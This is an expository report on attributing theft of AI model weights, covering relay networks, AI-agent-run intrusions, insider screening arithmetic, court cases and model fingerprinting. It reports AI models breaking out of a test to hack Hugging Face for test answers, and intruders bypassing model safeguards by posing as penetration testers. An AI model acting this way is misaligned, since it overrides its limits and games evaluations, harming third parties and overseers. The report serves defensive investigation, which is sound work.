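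Such networks make infrastructure overlap weaker as evidence. Their addresses change quickly, sometimes after only 31 days, as Mandiant told Computer Weekly, so a router that carried stolen weights in March may carry only its owner's traffic by May. Several groups may also use the same network. MITRE ATT&CK's *FLORAHOX Activity* describes one that combines hijacked devices with rented servers and has been used by several groups, including the China-linked ZIRCONIUM. If the developer and an earlier victim both find traffic from this network in their logs, the intruders may still have been two different groups. Some networks also have legitimate customers, so even a definite match may lead to someone who was only browsing privately.

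Analysts can still map the networks. Team Cymru's *An Introduction to Operational Relay Box (ORB) Networks* suggests looking for odd pairs of devices, such as home routers in Norway and Kenya, which seldom have a reason to exchange data. The NCSC recommends tracking networks by their TLS certificates. The program that connects devices to LapDogs, a network of more than 1,000 devices, apparently generates such certificates, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese "LapDogs" ORB Network Targets US and Asia*. The NCSC also advises organisations at the highest risk to follow traffic records upstream and to track each network as a group in its own right. In a weight theft, investigators would try to reach the entry point, where the thief's own connection should appear.

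The operator of a relay network may be a more useful suspect than its anonymous users. Integrity Technology Group, a Chinese company, controlled a network called Raptor Train that infected more than 200,000 devices in 2024. The FBI judged that the company was also responsible for the intrusions of a group known as Flax Typhoon. In that case, investigators found the intruders through the relay network. If a company only rents out its network, investigators would look for its customer records instead.

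Shared tools cause the same difficulty for malware. In 2013 FireEye described a "digital quartermaster", a supplier that provided the same software to several affiliated groups. Contractors such as the group that the FBI calls QTFY, which built its own scanning platform and proxy relay, also work for more than one government client. Suppose the unusual encryption routine in the invented case belongs to a contractor with six customers. The routine then identifies the contractor fairly well, but different customers may have attacked the chip designer and the AI developer. Analysts should track the supplier and each user as separate clusters, and merge users only when they share something that the supplier did not provide, such as a private server behind the relay network.

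### Three intrusions run by AI agents

Human intruders mistype commands, take breaks and have favourite techniques. AI agents can work through the night, and agents that run on the same model tend to share its habits, whoever is using them. Investigators may then learn more about the agent than about the people behind it from the traces on the victim's machines. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 had very different outcomes.

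In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected someone using Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A few of the break-ins succeeded. The company's report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude then did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations per second. The operators chose the targets, approved the move from scanning to breaking in, and decided what data to take. In one example, the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing work that had taken Claude one to four hours.

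The intruders relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, so a victim examining its own machines would have found little to distinguish the intruders from other hackers. Anthropic, however, could see the operators' accounts and what they asked Claude to do. It spent ten days mapping the campaign and banned accounts as it found them.

The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* recounts that Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in the attribution. Anthropic did not publish the basis for it, and its 13-page report contains no server addresses, file hashes or other indicators of compromise. British security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained to CyberScoop about this and about how hard it was for outsiders to verify the report. Other organisations need indicators to find out whether the same intruders attacked them, as the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed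 bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains. Google, by contrast, published more than a hundred domains with its account of UNC2814.

Anthropic may well be right. Account and payment records can be better evidence than anything on a victim's machines, and a company may have good reasons to keep them private. But Anthropic could have said what kind of evidence tied the accounts to a state without revealing the details. It also did not say which Chinese agency was responsible or whether GTG-1002 matched a group that other firms track. Collier and Ronis note that analysts may be highly confident about the country and much less so about the specific group, and readers of Anthropic's report cannot tell whether its confidence extends beyond the country.

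The Israeli security firm Dream could not determine which AI model an attacker used against Taiwanese government systems in early July 2026. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports that the attacker ran up to eight AI agents over four days. The agents mapped 21 systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records, then targeted the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. Dream found that the attacker had assembled the attack tool from two open-source frameworks for running agents and had bypassed the model's safeguards by calling the operation an "authorized penetration test". Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the intrusion without naming a source.

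Lee discusses the case as part of China's espionage against Taiwan, and the choice of targets is consistent with that. But the technical evidence Lee describes does not establish that China was responsible, since anyone can download open-source frameworks. Dream did not know which model the attacker used, so it did not know which company, if any, might have records of the attacker's account. If the attacker had downloaded a model and run it on private computers, no company would have such records.

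Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an AI agent system had broken into its production systems, and said it did not know which model the system used. The agents exploited the way Hugging Face processes datasets, stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. They ran in many temporary computing environments, called sandboxes, and received commands through public online services. Some of their activity was a decoy. Hugging Face had to examine more than 17,000 recorded events, and it reported the attack to law enforcement.

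Five days later, OpenAI said that its own models were responsible. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most powerful public model, and the other was a stronger, unreleased model. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills without the usual safeguards, and that they broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. OpenAI had detected the attack independently and contacted Hugging Face, which had already contained it.

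Until OpenAI came forward, an analyst could easily have suspected a state. The intruders used previously unknown software flaws, moved their command system from one service to another and left false trails. RAND treats the most advanced methods as evidence of a state or something close to it, and that second category now has to include a private company testing its own models. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?* that Meta has since announced that one of its AI systems also hacked another company. In hindsight, the choice of data was a better clue to the culprit than the sophistication of the attack, because few governments would mount such an attack to get the answers to a test.

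The case also shows how valuable an AI provider's records can be. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack in detail but could not name the culprit, whereas OpenAI could connect the attack to a particular test. OpenAI volunteered this information, but if a developer's agents took a competitor's weights, the best evidence might be in the developer's own logs. The developer would have the strongest reason to hide that evidence, and investigators would need a court order to get it.

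Even after OpenAI's admission, responsibility is open to dispute. Nobody appears to have told the models to attack Hugging Face, so there was no human operator for investigators to find. Woodward and Rogoyski object to saying the models went rogue, because people had decided to switch off the models' safeguards. On that view OpenAI is responsible, although none of its employees chose the victim.

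### Whether AI makes attribution harder

AI agents remove much of the evidence that the table lists as easy for an intruder to alter. They can work at any hour and in any language, and if they use common tools, their malware will match hundreds of clusters. An agent can also write a new program for each victim, which would save an intruder much of the usual work of replacing private malware. Lee adds that the companies behind Chinese models do not report criminal use of their products, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. According to the Taiwanese firm TeamT5, Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their volume of attacks after they handed scouting and malware development to DeepSeek and other open-source models.

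On the other hand, an intruder who uses a commercial model creates a new source of evidence, the model's provider. The provider may hold the intruder's instructions, account details and payments, and can group intrusions by them just as Mandiant does by malware. The malware catalogue Malpedia lists 37 numbered groups from Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report. Agents also keep detailed records of their work. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude wrote files on the services it had discovered, the credentials it had taken and the progress of each attack. Finding such files on a seized server would save investigators months of reconstructing the intrusion. The operators' own software for directing the agents may also be distinctive, even if every tool it calls is public.

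AI also speeds up the analysis. Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the timeline and separate real damage from decoys in hours, rather than the days it would normally take. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands, so it ran GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable Chinese model, on its own machines. A frontier developer whose weights are stolen could use one of its own models without those safeguards. It should not rely on the stolen model while that model is still suspected of involvement in the theft.

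Sorting evidence is easier than naming the culprit. *Advanced Persistent Threats* (Saha, 2025) presents ADAPT, a machine-learning system that groups the documents and programs used in attacks. A group of similar files may still belong to a contractor with several customers, so it may not identify the state responsible. The security practitioners Saha interviewed thought understanding an attacker's methods was more important than naming the group. A language model that names a group may only be repeating a published report about the same malware. A fair test would have to use intrusions not covered in any text available to the model and accept "unknown" as an answer.

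Whether AI helps or hinders an investigation therefore depends mostly on where the intruder's model ran. A careful state can run a downloadable model on its own computers and leave no provider with any records, but for now such models are less capable than the best closed ones. In July 2026, British and American government testers compared closed American models with Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights its developer was about to release. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on a simulated company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. That gap gives a state some reason to risk using an American company's model, as GTG-1002 did. This reason will weaken as downloadable models improve, and a thief who has a frontier model's weights can run that model in private for the next theft.

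## Identifying an insider

An insider who steals weights may leave no malware and no trail of rented servers, which gives investigators fewer links to earlier intrusions. But the developer can draw up a list of suspects that should include the thief. The difficulty is narrowing that list without removing the thief or wrongly focusing on someone innocent.

### From an access list to a few names

In the invented case, investigators list everyone who could reach the stolen version's cluster between 2 and 6 March. They need the permissions as they were in March, since people may have changed teams or left the company since then. The list includes the researchers who were training the model, administrators who could have given themselves access, the cloud provider's technicians, and anyone who could instruct an AI agent on the cluster. If the developer had put different marks in different copies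 of the model, a mark in the stolen copy could shorten the list.

Investigators then compare the names with other records, all of which can mislead.

| Record | What might point to a thief | A common innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Access logs | Reading weight files that the person's work did not require | A colleague asked for help, or somebody else used the login |
| Badge records and video | Presence in the building when the copying happened | A deadline |
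| Travel | An undeclared trip, or a one-way ticket soon after the theft | A family visit or a new job |
| Devices | An unknown disk connected to a work laptop, or uploads to a private account | Personal backups |
| Money | Unexplained income, or secret work for a rival | A sale of shares, or freelance work |

Sudden wealth is probably weaker evidence at a frontier developer than at a government agency, because many of the developer's employees own shares that can explain it.

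The developer can examine its own logs, badge records and video without anyone noticing. Obtaining bank records or searching a home usually requires the police and a court. In the United States, the government generally needs an order from a special court to secretly surveil a suspected foreign agent, and to get one it has to show probable cause that the person is working for a foreign power. Being one of forty people with access to a cluster is far from enough to establish probable cause.

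Investigators should finish their covert checks before interviewing anyone, because a thief who has been questioned knows to start deleting evidence. The most useful questions are ones whose answers can be verified, such as where somebody was on a particular night and who else uses their laptop. A false answer is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove theft, because people also lie to hide an affair or a second job.

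Nobody on the list should help run the inquiry. Peter Williams, a former executive of the US defence contractor L3Harris, pleaded guilty in 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets, as Arab News' *US imposes cyber-related sanctions on Russian, UAE individuals and entities* (2026) recounts. He had stolen eight techniques for exploiting software flaws that had no fix and, according to prosecutors, had overseen the company's own inquiry into the leak. The State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) imposed sanctions over the theft on Operation Zero, a Russian broker that advertises to various customers, including the Russian government. Identifying the thief and the broker therefore does not by itself show which customer received the stolen techniques.

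### When somebody else uses the login

A log entry shows that a computer accepted a credential, but someone other than the credential's owner may have used it. In 2021, for example, hackers captured a Microsoft engineer's login token. Colleagues also share passwords and leave laptops unlocked. An AI agent may work under its user's account while the user is asleep, and an administrator may be able to reset a colleague's password, use the account and then edit the log.

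Investigators need evidence that ties the session in which the weights were copied to a person. They check whether the login came from the account owner's usual laptop, whether it required a physical security key, and what the owner was doing at the time. If the laptop was copying files at the owner's home while the owner was paying for petrol 40 miles away, somebody else was using it or a program was running on it. Both guilty and innocent people may say they were hacked, so investigators also check the laptop for malware and the account for logins from unfamiliar addresses. Finding neither makes the claim less likely but does not disprove it, because a capable intruder may have deleted the traces.

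Google had a system for catching some of these contradictions when one of its engineers, Linwei Ding, stole its trade secrets. According to the Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024), Google collected badge scans, login addresses and two-factor authentication records in one database. The system would raise an alert if an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account logged in from another.

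This works against a stolen password, but it assumes that employees carry their own badges. According to the indictment, as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office on 4, 6 and 8 December 2023, while Ding was in China. The colleague told Google that Ding had asked for this. Google discovered the scans by reviewing surveillance footage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024). An investigator with only the badge records would have placed Ding in California on all three days.

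### How many innocent people a screen flags

Suppose a developer has 1,000 staff and exactly one of them is the thief. The developer runs everybody's records through a screen that catches 99 percent of thieves and wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent people. The screen will on average flag

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 999 = 0.99 + 9.99 ≈ 11 people.

The probability that any one of them is the thief is

0.99 ÷ 10.98 ≈ 0.09, or about 9 percent.

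About ten of the eleven employees flagged by the screen are innocent, because it tested so many innocent people. A manager who hears that the screen is "99 percent accurate" may wrongly conclude that a flagged employee is almost certainly guilty. If there is only an even chance that an insider did it, the probability that a flagged employee is guilty drops from about 9 percent to just under 5 percent.

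Narrowing the list before running the screen helps a great deal. If only forty people could reach the cluster and the thief is certainly one of them, the same screen has a 99 percent chance of flagging the thief and flags, on average, 0.39 innocent people. The probability that a flagged person is the thief is then about 72 percent (0.99 ÷ 1.38). This figure assumes that the thief is on the list. If a forty-first person borrowed a login, everyone the screen flags is innocent.

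A second test can also help, provided that it does not repeat the errors of the first. Take the eleven people flagged out of 1,000 and apply a test that catches 90 percent of thieves and wrongly flags 5 percent of the innocent. If the two tests are independent, anyone who fails both is the thief with a probability of

(0.99 × 0.90) ÷ (0.99 × 0.90 + 9.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.64.

Suppose the first test flags people who log in at odd hours and the second flags people who often phone abroad. Employees with family in Asia may do both for the same reason. In the extreme case, the second test flags exactly the same people as the first, and the probability stays at 9 percent even though each suspect has been flagged twice.

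Real screens are unlikely to be this accurate, and developers seldom know the error rates because they have caught too few thieves to measure them. The same arithmetic applies to vetting staff before a theft. Gekker and colleagues include personnel vetting adapted to sensitive AI work among their priorities for AI security. Vetting may deter some thieves and exclude others, but would-be thieves are even rarer, so most of the people flagged will have done nothing wrong.

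### What Linwei Ding took

Ding joined Google in May 2019 and worked on software for the data centres where it trains large AI models. From 21 May 2022 until May 2023, he copied confidential documents into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a private Google Cloud account. This method helped him avoid immediate detection. His job gave him legitimate access to the information, so reading it would not have looked suspicious.

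The documents described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The charges did not concern model weights. The government's count of the files rose from more than 500 in the first indictment to more than 1,000 in the Justice Department's February 2025 announcement of new charges. By the trial, it was 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

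Ding was meanwhile working with two Chinese companies without telling Google. In June 2022 the chief executive of Rongshu, a young AI company, offered him the job of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 Ding had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. In a document shared with a chat group, the company said it had experience with Google's platform and would "just need to replicate and upgrade it".

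### How Google noticed

Google first caught Ding over a much smaller transfer, when he uploaded more files to a second private account on 2 December 2023. An investigator questioned him on 8 December. Ding said he had wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the hundreds of files he had taken earlier. The colleague in California scanned Ding's badge that same day.

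Six days later Ding booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. He also downloaded the stolen files to his own computer after the interview, less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. On 29 December Google learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing a month earlier. It locked his laptop, searched his past network activity and found the uploads of 2022 and 2023. The FBI carried out its first search warrant on 6 January, the day before the flight.

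Google responded quickly to the upload of 2 December, but it questioned Ding on 8 December, before it had found his earlier uploads. The records that exposed him three weeks later already existed. If investigators had searched them first, they could have asked him about the 500 files and would have had good reason to lock the laptop that day. They searched the records only after news of a speech in Beijing, which network monitoring would not have detected.

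By January 2024 there was little doubt that Ding had taken the files. They were in his private account, he had spoken to an investigator about the last upload, and his own companies had a use for the information. Together, this evidence was much stronger than a login alone would have been.

### The state link fails in court

A San Francisco jury convicted Ding on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The jury deliberated for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Economic espionage, unlike theft of trade secrets, requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

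Judge Vince Chhabria had ruled earlier that the espionage law does not require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, or the thief to have handed anything over, Courthouse News reports. So even a secure conviction would not have shown that China ordered the theft. The legal tests for attributing a person's act to a state are separate and stricter.

Prosecutors relied mainly on what Ding did in late 2023, when he applied for a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai and wrote that he would help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. They also presented evidence that he planned to work with two entities controlled by the Chinese government on a supercomputer and on custom chips.

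Chhabria objected that the uploads ended in spring 2023, while the evidence of Ding's interest in state customers began that September. At a hearing before the ruling, he found it very hard to infer Ding's intent in April from what Ding did in the autumn. Prosecutors replied that Ding could have had the plan since May 2022 and that the December 2023 download was part of the same continuing crime. Chhabria answered that the theft was complete by April and that prosecutors had never told the jury that the December download was also a theft.

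Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 Chhabria overturned all seven espionage convictions and let the seven theft convictions stand. In the central passage of the ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he found that the trial produced no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government, or that Ding meant to give trade secrets to anyone in the government. At most, Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023. Chhabria also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

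This failure was partly one of presentation. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, told the court that the government could have fixed the timing problem with a few sentences at trial, by arguing that Ding intended to benefit China when he downloaded the files. That might have helped, but prosecutors would still have had to show more than a wish to sell to state customers, which most large technology companies in China share. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* distinguishes a commercial recipient in China from the Chinese government.

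The ruling means that the evidence at trial could not prove the required intent beyond reasonable doubt. It does not show that the Chinese government had no part in the affair. The question is still open in law, because the Justice Department is appealing the acquittal and, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, Ding is appealing the theft conviction. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that on 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a year in prison less one day and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine.

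### Sanctions without a state

On 19 October 2026, two months after the acquittal, the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that one was MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that had invested in Zhisuan, and that the other three are linked to MiraclePlus. The official listing, OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), blocks the property of the MiraclePlus funds it names, bars Americans from making significant investments in them, and prohibits almost all transactions with them except the import of goods.

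The State Department said that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from a significant theft of American trade secrets. That accusation does not require any link to the Chinese government, so the sanctions are consistent with the acquittal. They penalise the businesses around Ding but add no evidence about who, if anyone, backed those businesses. China's commerce ministry nevertheless replied on behalf of the country, expressing "firm opposition", promising unspecified "necessary measures" and saying that China's progress in AI did not come from stolen secrets.

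### The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026 prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer over a hidden recording device. The allegations are untested, and no plea had been reported by mid-October. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* says the device was inside toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI found it on 30 September and allegedly found a second one in an unattended bag on 5 October. OpenAI says it used its own models to understand the device and work out who had planted it.

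*The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the engineer joined OpenAI in July 2025 and that the company dismissed him on 9 October, the day of his arrest. He is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, and faces up to five years in prison. OpenAI says that nobody took weights, source code or customer data.

The Justice Department's counterintelligence section assisted the case, and the US attorney called it a matter of national security. But prosecutors have not alleged that a foreign government directed the engineer, and the material they have released includes no motive. The engineer, his wife and another relative had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, which prosecutors cited to argue that he might flee if he learned of the case. The tickets are very weak evidence of a state sponsor, because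 people fly to a country for many reasons unrelated to its intelligence service. The recordings could be more informative, but the device was encrypted, and the released material does not show whether investigators have read it.

### Vault 7 and the Shadow Brokers

In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing documents about the CIA's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. Investigators compared the published files with the CIA's dated backups and traced them to a backup made on 3 March 2016. System records showed that somebody had opened that backup on 20 April 2016.

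That evening, somebody had also returned part of the system to an earlier state in which Joshua Schulte, a programmer on the team, still had administrator rights that the CIA had since revoked. The intruder later restored the system and deleted logs. Schulte had long been in dispute with a colleague and managers. In 2020, a first jury could not agree on the main charges, after the defence had argued that many others could have reached the files. A second jury convicted him in 2022, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison for these crimes and for possessing images of child abuse. Prosecutors described him as an angry employee and did not claim that a foreign state had directed the theft.

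Even in this case, investigators depended on the publication to discover the theft. A CIA task force concluded in 2017 that if a foreign state had taken the data and not published it, the agency might still not know about the loss. It found that users of the system shared administrator passwords and that nobody monitored their activity. The thief might have taken anywhere from 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes.

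In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers started releasing hacking tools from the National Security Agency (NSA). Criminals and states later used one of them, EternalBlue, in attacks that did great damage around the world. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were.

Harold Martin, an NSA contractor with the right access, looked like a strong suspect in the Shadow Brokers leak. The FBI arrested him in August 2016, the month of the group's first release, and found about 50 terabytes of data, much of it secret, at his home. Shortly before that release, an account that the FBI linked to Martin had sent cryptic messages to researchers at Kaspersky. Yet the group went on posting while he was in custody. Investigators could not connect him to the leak, and prosecutors never charged him with passing anything to the group. Martin pleaded guilty to keeping secret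 material and was sentenced to nine years in prison.

One likely reason for the difference is where the stolen files had been. The CIA documents came from an internal store, and investigators could match them to one backup and the evening it was copied. The NSA used its tools on other people's computers, so a rival could have captured some of them without an insider's help. Press reports described a theory that an NSA operator had left tools on an outside server. Symantec later found that a Chinese group had used versions of some of the tools months before the Shadow Brokers appeared.

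Model weights are more like the CIA's files while they stay on the developer's own cluster. Once the developer has sent copies to cloud providers and outside testers, an investigation could end like the NSA's, with several possible routes and no way to tell which one the thief used.

### Scientists wrongly accused

Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, came under suspicion in the 1990s after US officials concluded that China had obtained secrets of the W-88 nuclear warhead. The laboratory fired Lee in March 1999, and newspapers named him as a suspected spy. He later spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, although prosecutors never charged him with spying. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one of 59 counts of mishandling secret information, and the judge apologised for the conditions in which the government had held him.

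A later Justice Department review found that the inquiry had settled on Los Alamos and on Wen Ho Lee too early, although people at many other sites had the warhead information. Because investigators had already left out most of the alternatives, what they later learned about Lee seemed more incriminating than it was. The early focus on Lee also meant that for years nobody looked for the real source, if there was one.

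Investigators misunderstood genuine emails in the case of Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University. The FBI arrested Xi in May 2015, and prosecutors accused him of sending Chinese colleagues the design of a "pocket heater", a laboratory device that he had agreed to keep confidential. Other physicists, including one of the device's inventors, explained that the diagrams in his emails showed something else. Prosecutors dropped the case that September, but Xi had already lost his position as department chair. An AI developer could make the same mistake with an employee who emails a large file of weights to a colleague abroad. Before anyone makes an arrest, someone should check whether the file is a publicly available model.

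Louis Freeh, then the director of the FBI, defended the Lee prosecution against such criticism before the Senate. Lee had copied nuclear weapons codes onto portable tapes, some of which the FBI never recovered, and his plea agreement required him to explain what had happened to them. The copying justified an inquiry into the tapes, but it is not evidence that Lee gave the warhead's design to China. In 2022 the Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage that critics accused of targeting scientists of Chinese descent. Matthew Olsen, the official who ended it, said a review had found no prosecutions based on bias, but conceded that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias.

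The strongest reply is that a guilty insider may escape while investigators wait. The FBI first searched a day before Ding was due to leave the country. Had investigators held back for fear of accusing another innocent scientist, he could have been in Beijing with the files. But Google and the FBI acted on what Ding had done, based on his uploads, a false statement and a ticket. Ancestry or relatives in China would have added almost no evidence, because thousands of innocent engineers share them. Screening for them would also have missed Williams, an Australian whose buyer was Russian.

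A developer can act before it is sure who the culprit is. It can suspend access and copy work laptops within an hour, and restore access later if it was wrong, whereas an arrest or a leaked name can end a career. If it suspends all eleven people the screen flagged, about ten of them will be innocent, so it should keep paying all eleven, keep their names private, and tell each one as soon as the evidence clears them.

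## Evidence from the stolen model

Investigators sometimes find a suspicious model before they have a suspect, for example on a seized server or in a foreign company's chat service. The developer can then look for a model fingerprint, a property of its own model's weights or behaviour that shows whether another model is a copy. It can test the suspicious model's weights directly if it has them. Otherwise, it has to rely on the model's answers to questions, or sometimes only on a text that the model may have written.

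### Comparing two sets of weights

A hash identifies only an unaltered copy, and comparing two files number by number can also fail. Each layer of a model contains thousands of hidden units, small calculations that feed the next layer, and the file can list them in any order. If a thief reorders the units and moves their connections with them, the file looks different but the model gives the same answers. *FNF* (2026), a paper on fingerprinting, points out that rescaling some of the weights can have the same effect.

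Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, base a statistical test on this arbitrary order. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to refute, is that the two models started their training from independent random numbers. If so, unit 17 of one model has no more reason to resemble unit 17 of the other than unit 900. If one model is a copy, units in the same position still resemble each other, even after more training. The tester therefore measures how similar the two models are, then shuffles the hidden units of one of them many times and measures the similarity again after each shuffle. The p-value is

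p = (1 + shuffles at least as similar as the original order) ÷ (1 + all shuffles).

If none of 99 shuffles is as similar as the original order, the p-value is 1/100, or 0.01. A faster version pairs each unit with the most similar unit in the other model and calculates the probability that so many pairs would have the same position by chance. It can reach far smaller p-values without more shuffling.

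A p-value of 0.01 means that independent models would match this closely in only one of a hundred comparisons. The chance that the suspect is innocent also depends on how likely the theft was before the test, so it is not simply 1 percent. For copied models, the faster version gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷. A value that low rules out coincidence, and investigators should be more concerned that someone loaded the wrong file.

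Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs of 21 models built like Meta's Llama 7B and correctly identified the 69 related pairs. One of the related models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount Meta used for the original. They also trained two models on the same data from different random starts. Sixteen tests on this pair gave p-values between 0.03 and 0.93, with one below 0.05, which is about what chance would produce.

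A thief can defeat the simple test by shuffling the copied model's units. Zhu and colleagues' more robust test uses two weight matrices that the thief has to shuffle in the same way to keep the model working. It pairs up the units of the two models once with each matrix and checks whether the pairings agree, as they do in a copy even after shuffling. This test has no mathematical guarantee, but on the 141 unrelated pairs its results were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as real p-values would be. It also works on pruned models, which have had parts removed to save space, and it identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had reused in a smaller model. *SELF* (2025), a different weight fingerprint, linked a merged model to the models whose weights were combined to make it.

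Adding random noise to the weights would ruin the model before it hid the copying. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, added noise as large as the typical weight to the table in which Llama-3.2-3B stores its vocabulary. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 54 percent to 26, about the level of guessing, while their measure of similarity stayed above 99 percent of its maximum. Replacing the vocabulary and retraining the model hid the copying only briefly. The match was not significant after 1.6 billion tokens of retraining but was overwhelming after 3.3 billion.

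These results are good, but most published tests are easier than a real case. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *SeedPrints* that earlier studies may give a false sense of security because they mainly looked at fine-tuned models, whose relation to the original model is considerably easier to detect.

Even when a suspect model is certain to match a stolen one, the match may have an innocent explanation. Zhu and colleagues found that Miqu-70B, the model that leaked from Mistral, is not independent of Meta's Llama 2-70B. A model that matches Miqu could therefore have been built from Mistral's files or, like Miqu itself, from Llama 2. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that their method cannot yet tell which of two related models is closer to a third. A developer that has released a model related to the stolen one will need other evidence to show which of the two the suspect copied.

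### Questioning a model from outside

If the suspect model is only available as a chat service, the developer can test it with a secret trigger phrase. To do this, the developer must have trained its model before the theft to answer a few meaningless phrases with fixed replies. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that such training barely affected a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, whose zero-shot MMLU score fell from 52.2 to 51.3 percent.

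The developer does not need every trigger to survive. Suppose it planted ten, and an unrelated model has a one in 1,000 chance of giving the right reply to each. If only four still work, the probability of a coincidence is about

210 × (1 ÷ 1,000)⁴ ≈ 2 in 10 billion,

where 210 is the number of ways to choose four triggers out of ten. This calculation is valid only if the developer fixed its list in advance. Otherwise it could try thousands of phrases and report the four that worked.

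Some planted fingerprints survive changes to the model much better than others. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) describes one that hides a code in the pattern of a model's answers. Nearly all the code's bits were still readable after fine-tuning on three common datasets, and at least 96.9 percent survived when the model's weights were compressed to four bits each. Most also survived pruning of 10 to 40 percent of the model. *EverTracer* (2025) had a success rate of 72 percent after a careful kind of pruning but less than 30 percent after three cruder kinds. The paper argues that the signal was still reliable because it scored above 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score like that might justify a closer look but is much too weak to support an accusation. Merging a fingerprinted model with others can also weaken a trigger, because the other models never learned it.

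A thief who discovers a trigger phrase can block it or train the model to ignore it. Every test exposes the phrase to whoever runs the service, so the developer should use its triggers sparingly. Some models have distinctive traits that work like triggers but were not planted for that purpose. Zhang and Goldstein recount a reported case in which the makers of MiniCPM recognised their model in another, Llama3-V, by asking it about rare inscriptions on ancient Chinese oracle bones.

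A developer that planted nothing can still compare ordinary answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send the same random prompts to the suspect, the possible parent and a set of unrelated control models, and look only at the first token of each answer. They then test whether the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with every control. Suppose that over 1,000 prompts it agrees with the stolen model 62 percent of the time and with the closest control 41 percent of the time. The gap is

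0.21 ÷ √(2 × 0.515 × 0.485 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 9.4 standard errors,

far more than chance would produce. A gap of three percentage points would be only 1.4 standard errors, too few to conclude anything. With 10,000 prompts the same small gap would be 4.3 standard errors and highly significant, although similar training data might be the whole explanation.

Nikolić and colleagues tested over 600 models with up to 4 billion weights, far smaller than frontier models. With 3,000 prompts, their method found 80 to 90 percent of the derived models, and 90 to 95 percent of the models it flagged were derived. With more prompts, it found more of the derived models, but a larger share of the models it flagged were not derived. The choice of control models mattered even more. With only four drawn at random from a varied collection, fewer than 10 percent of the flagged models were derived.

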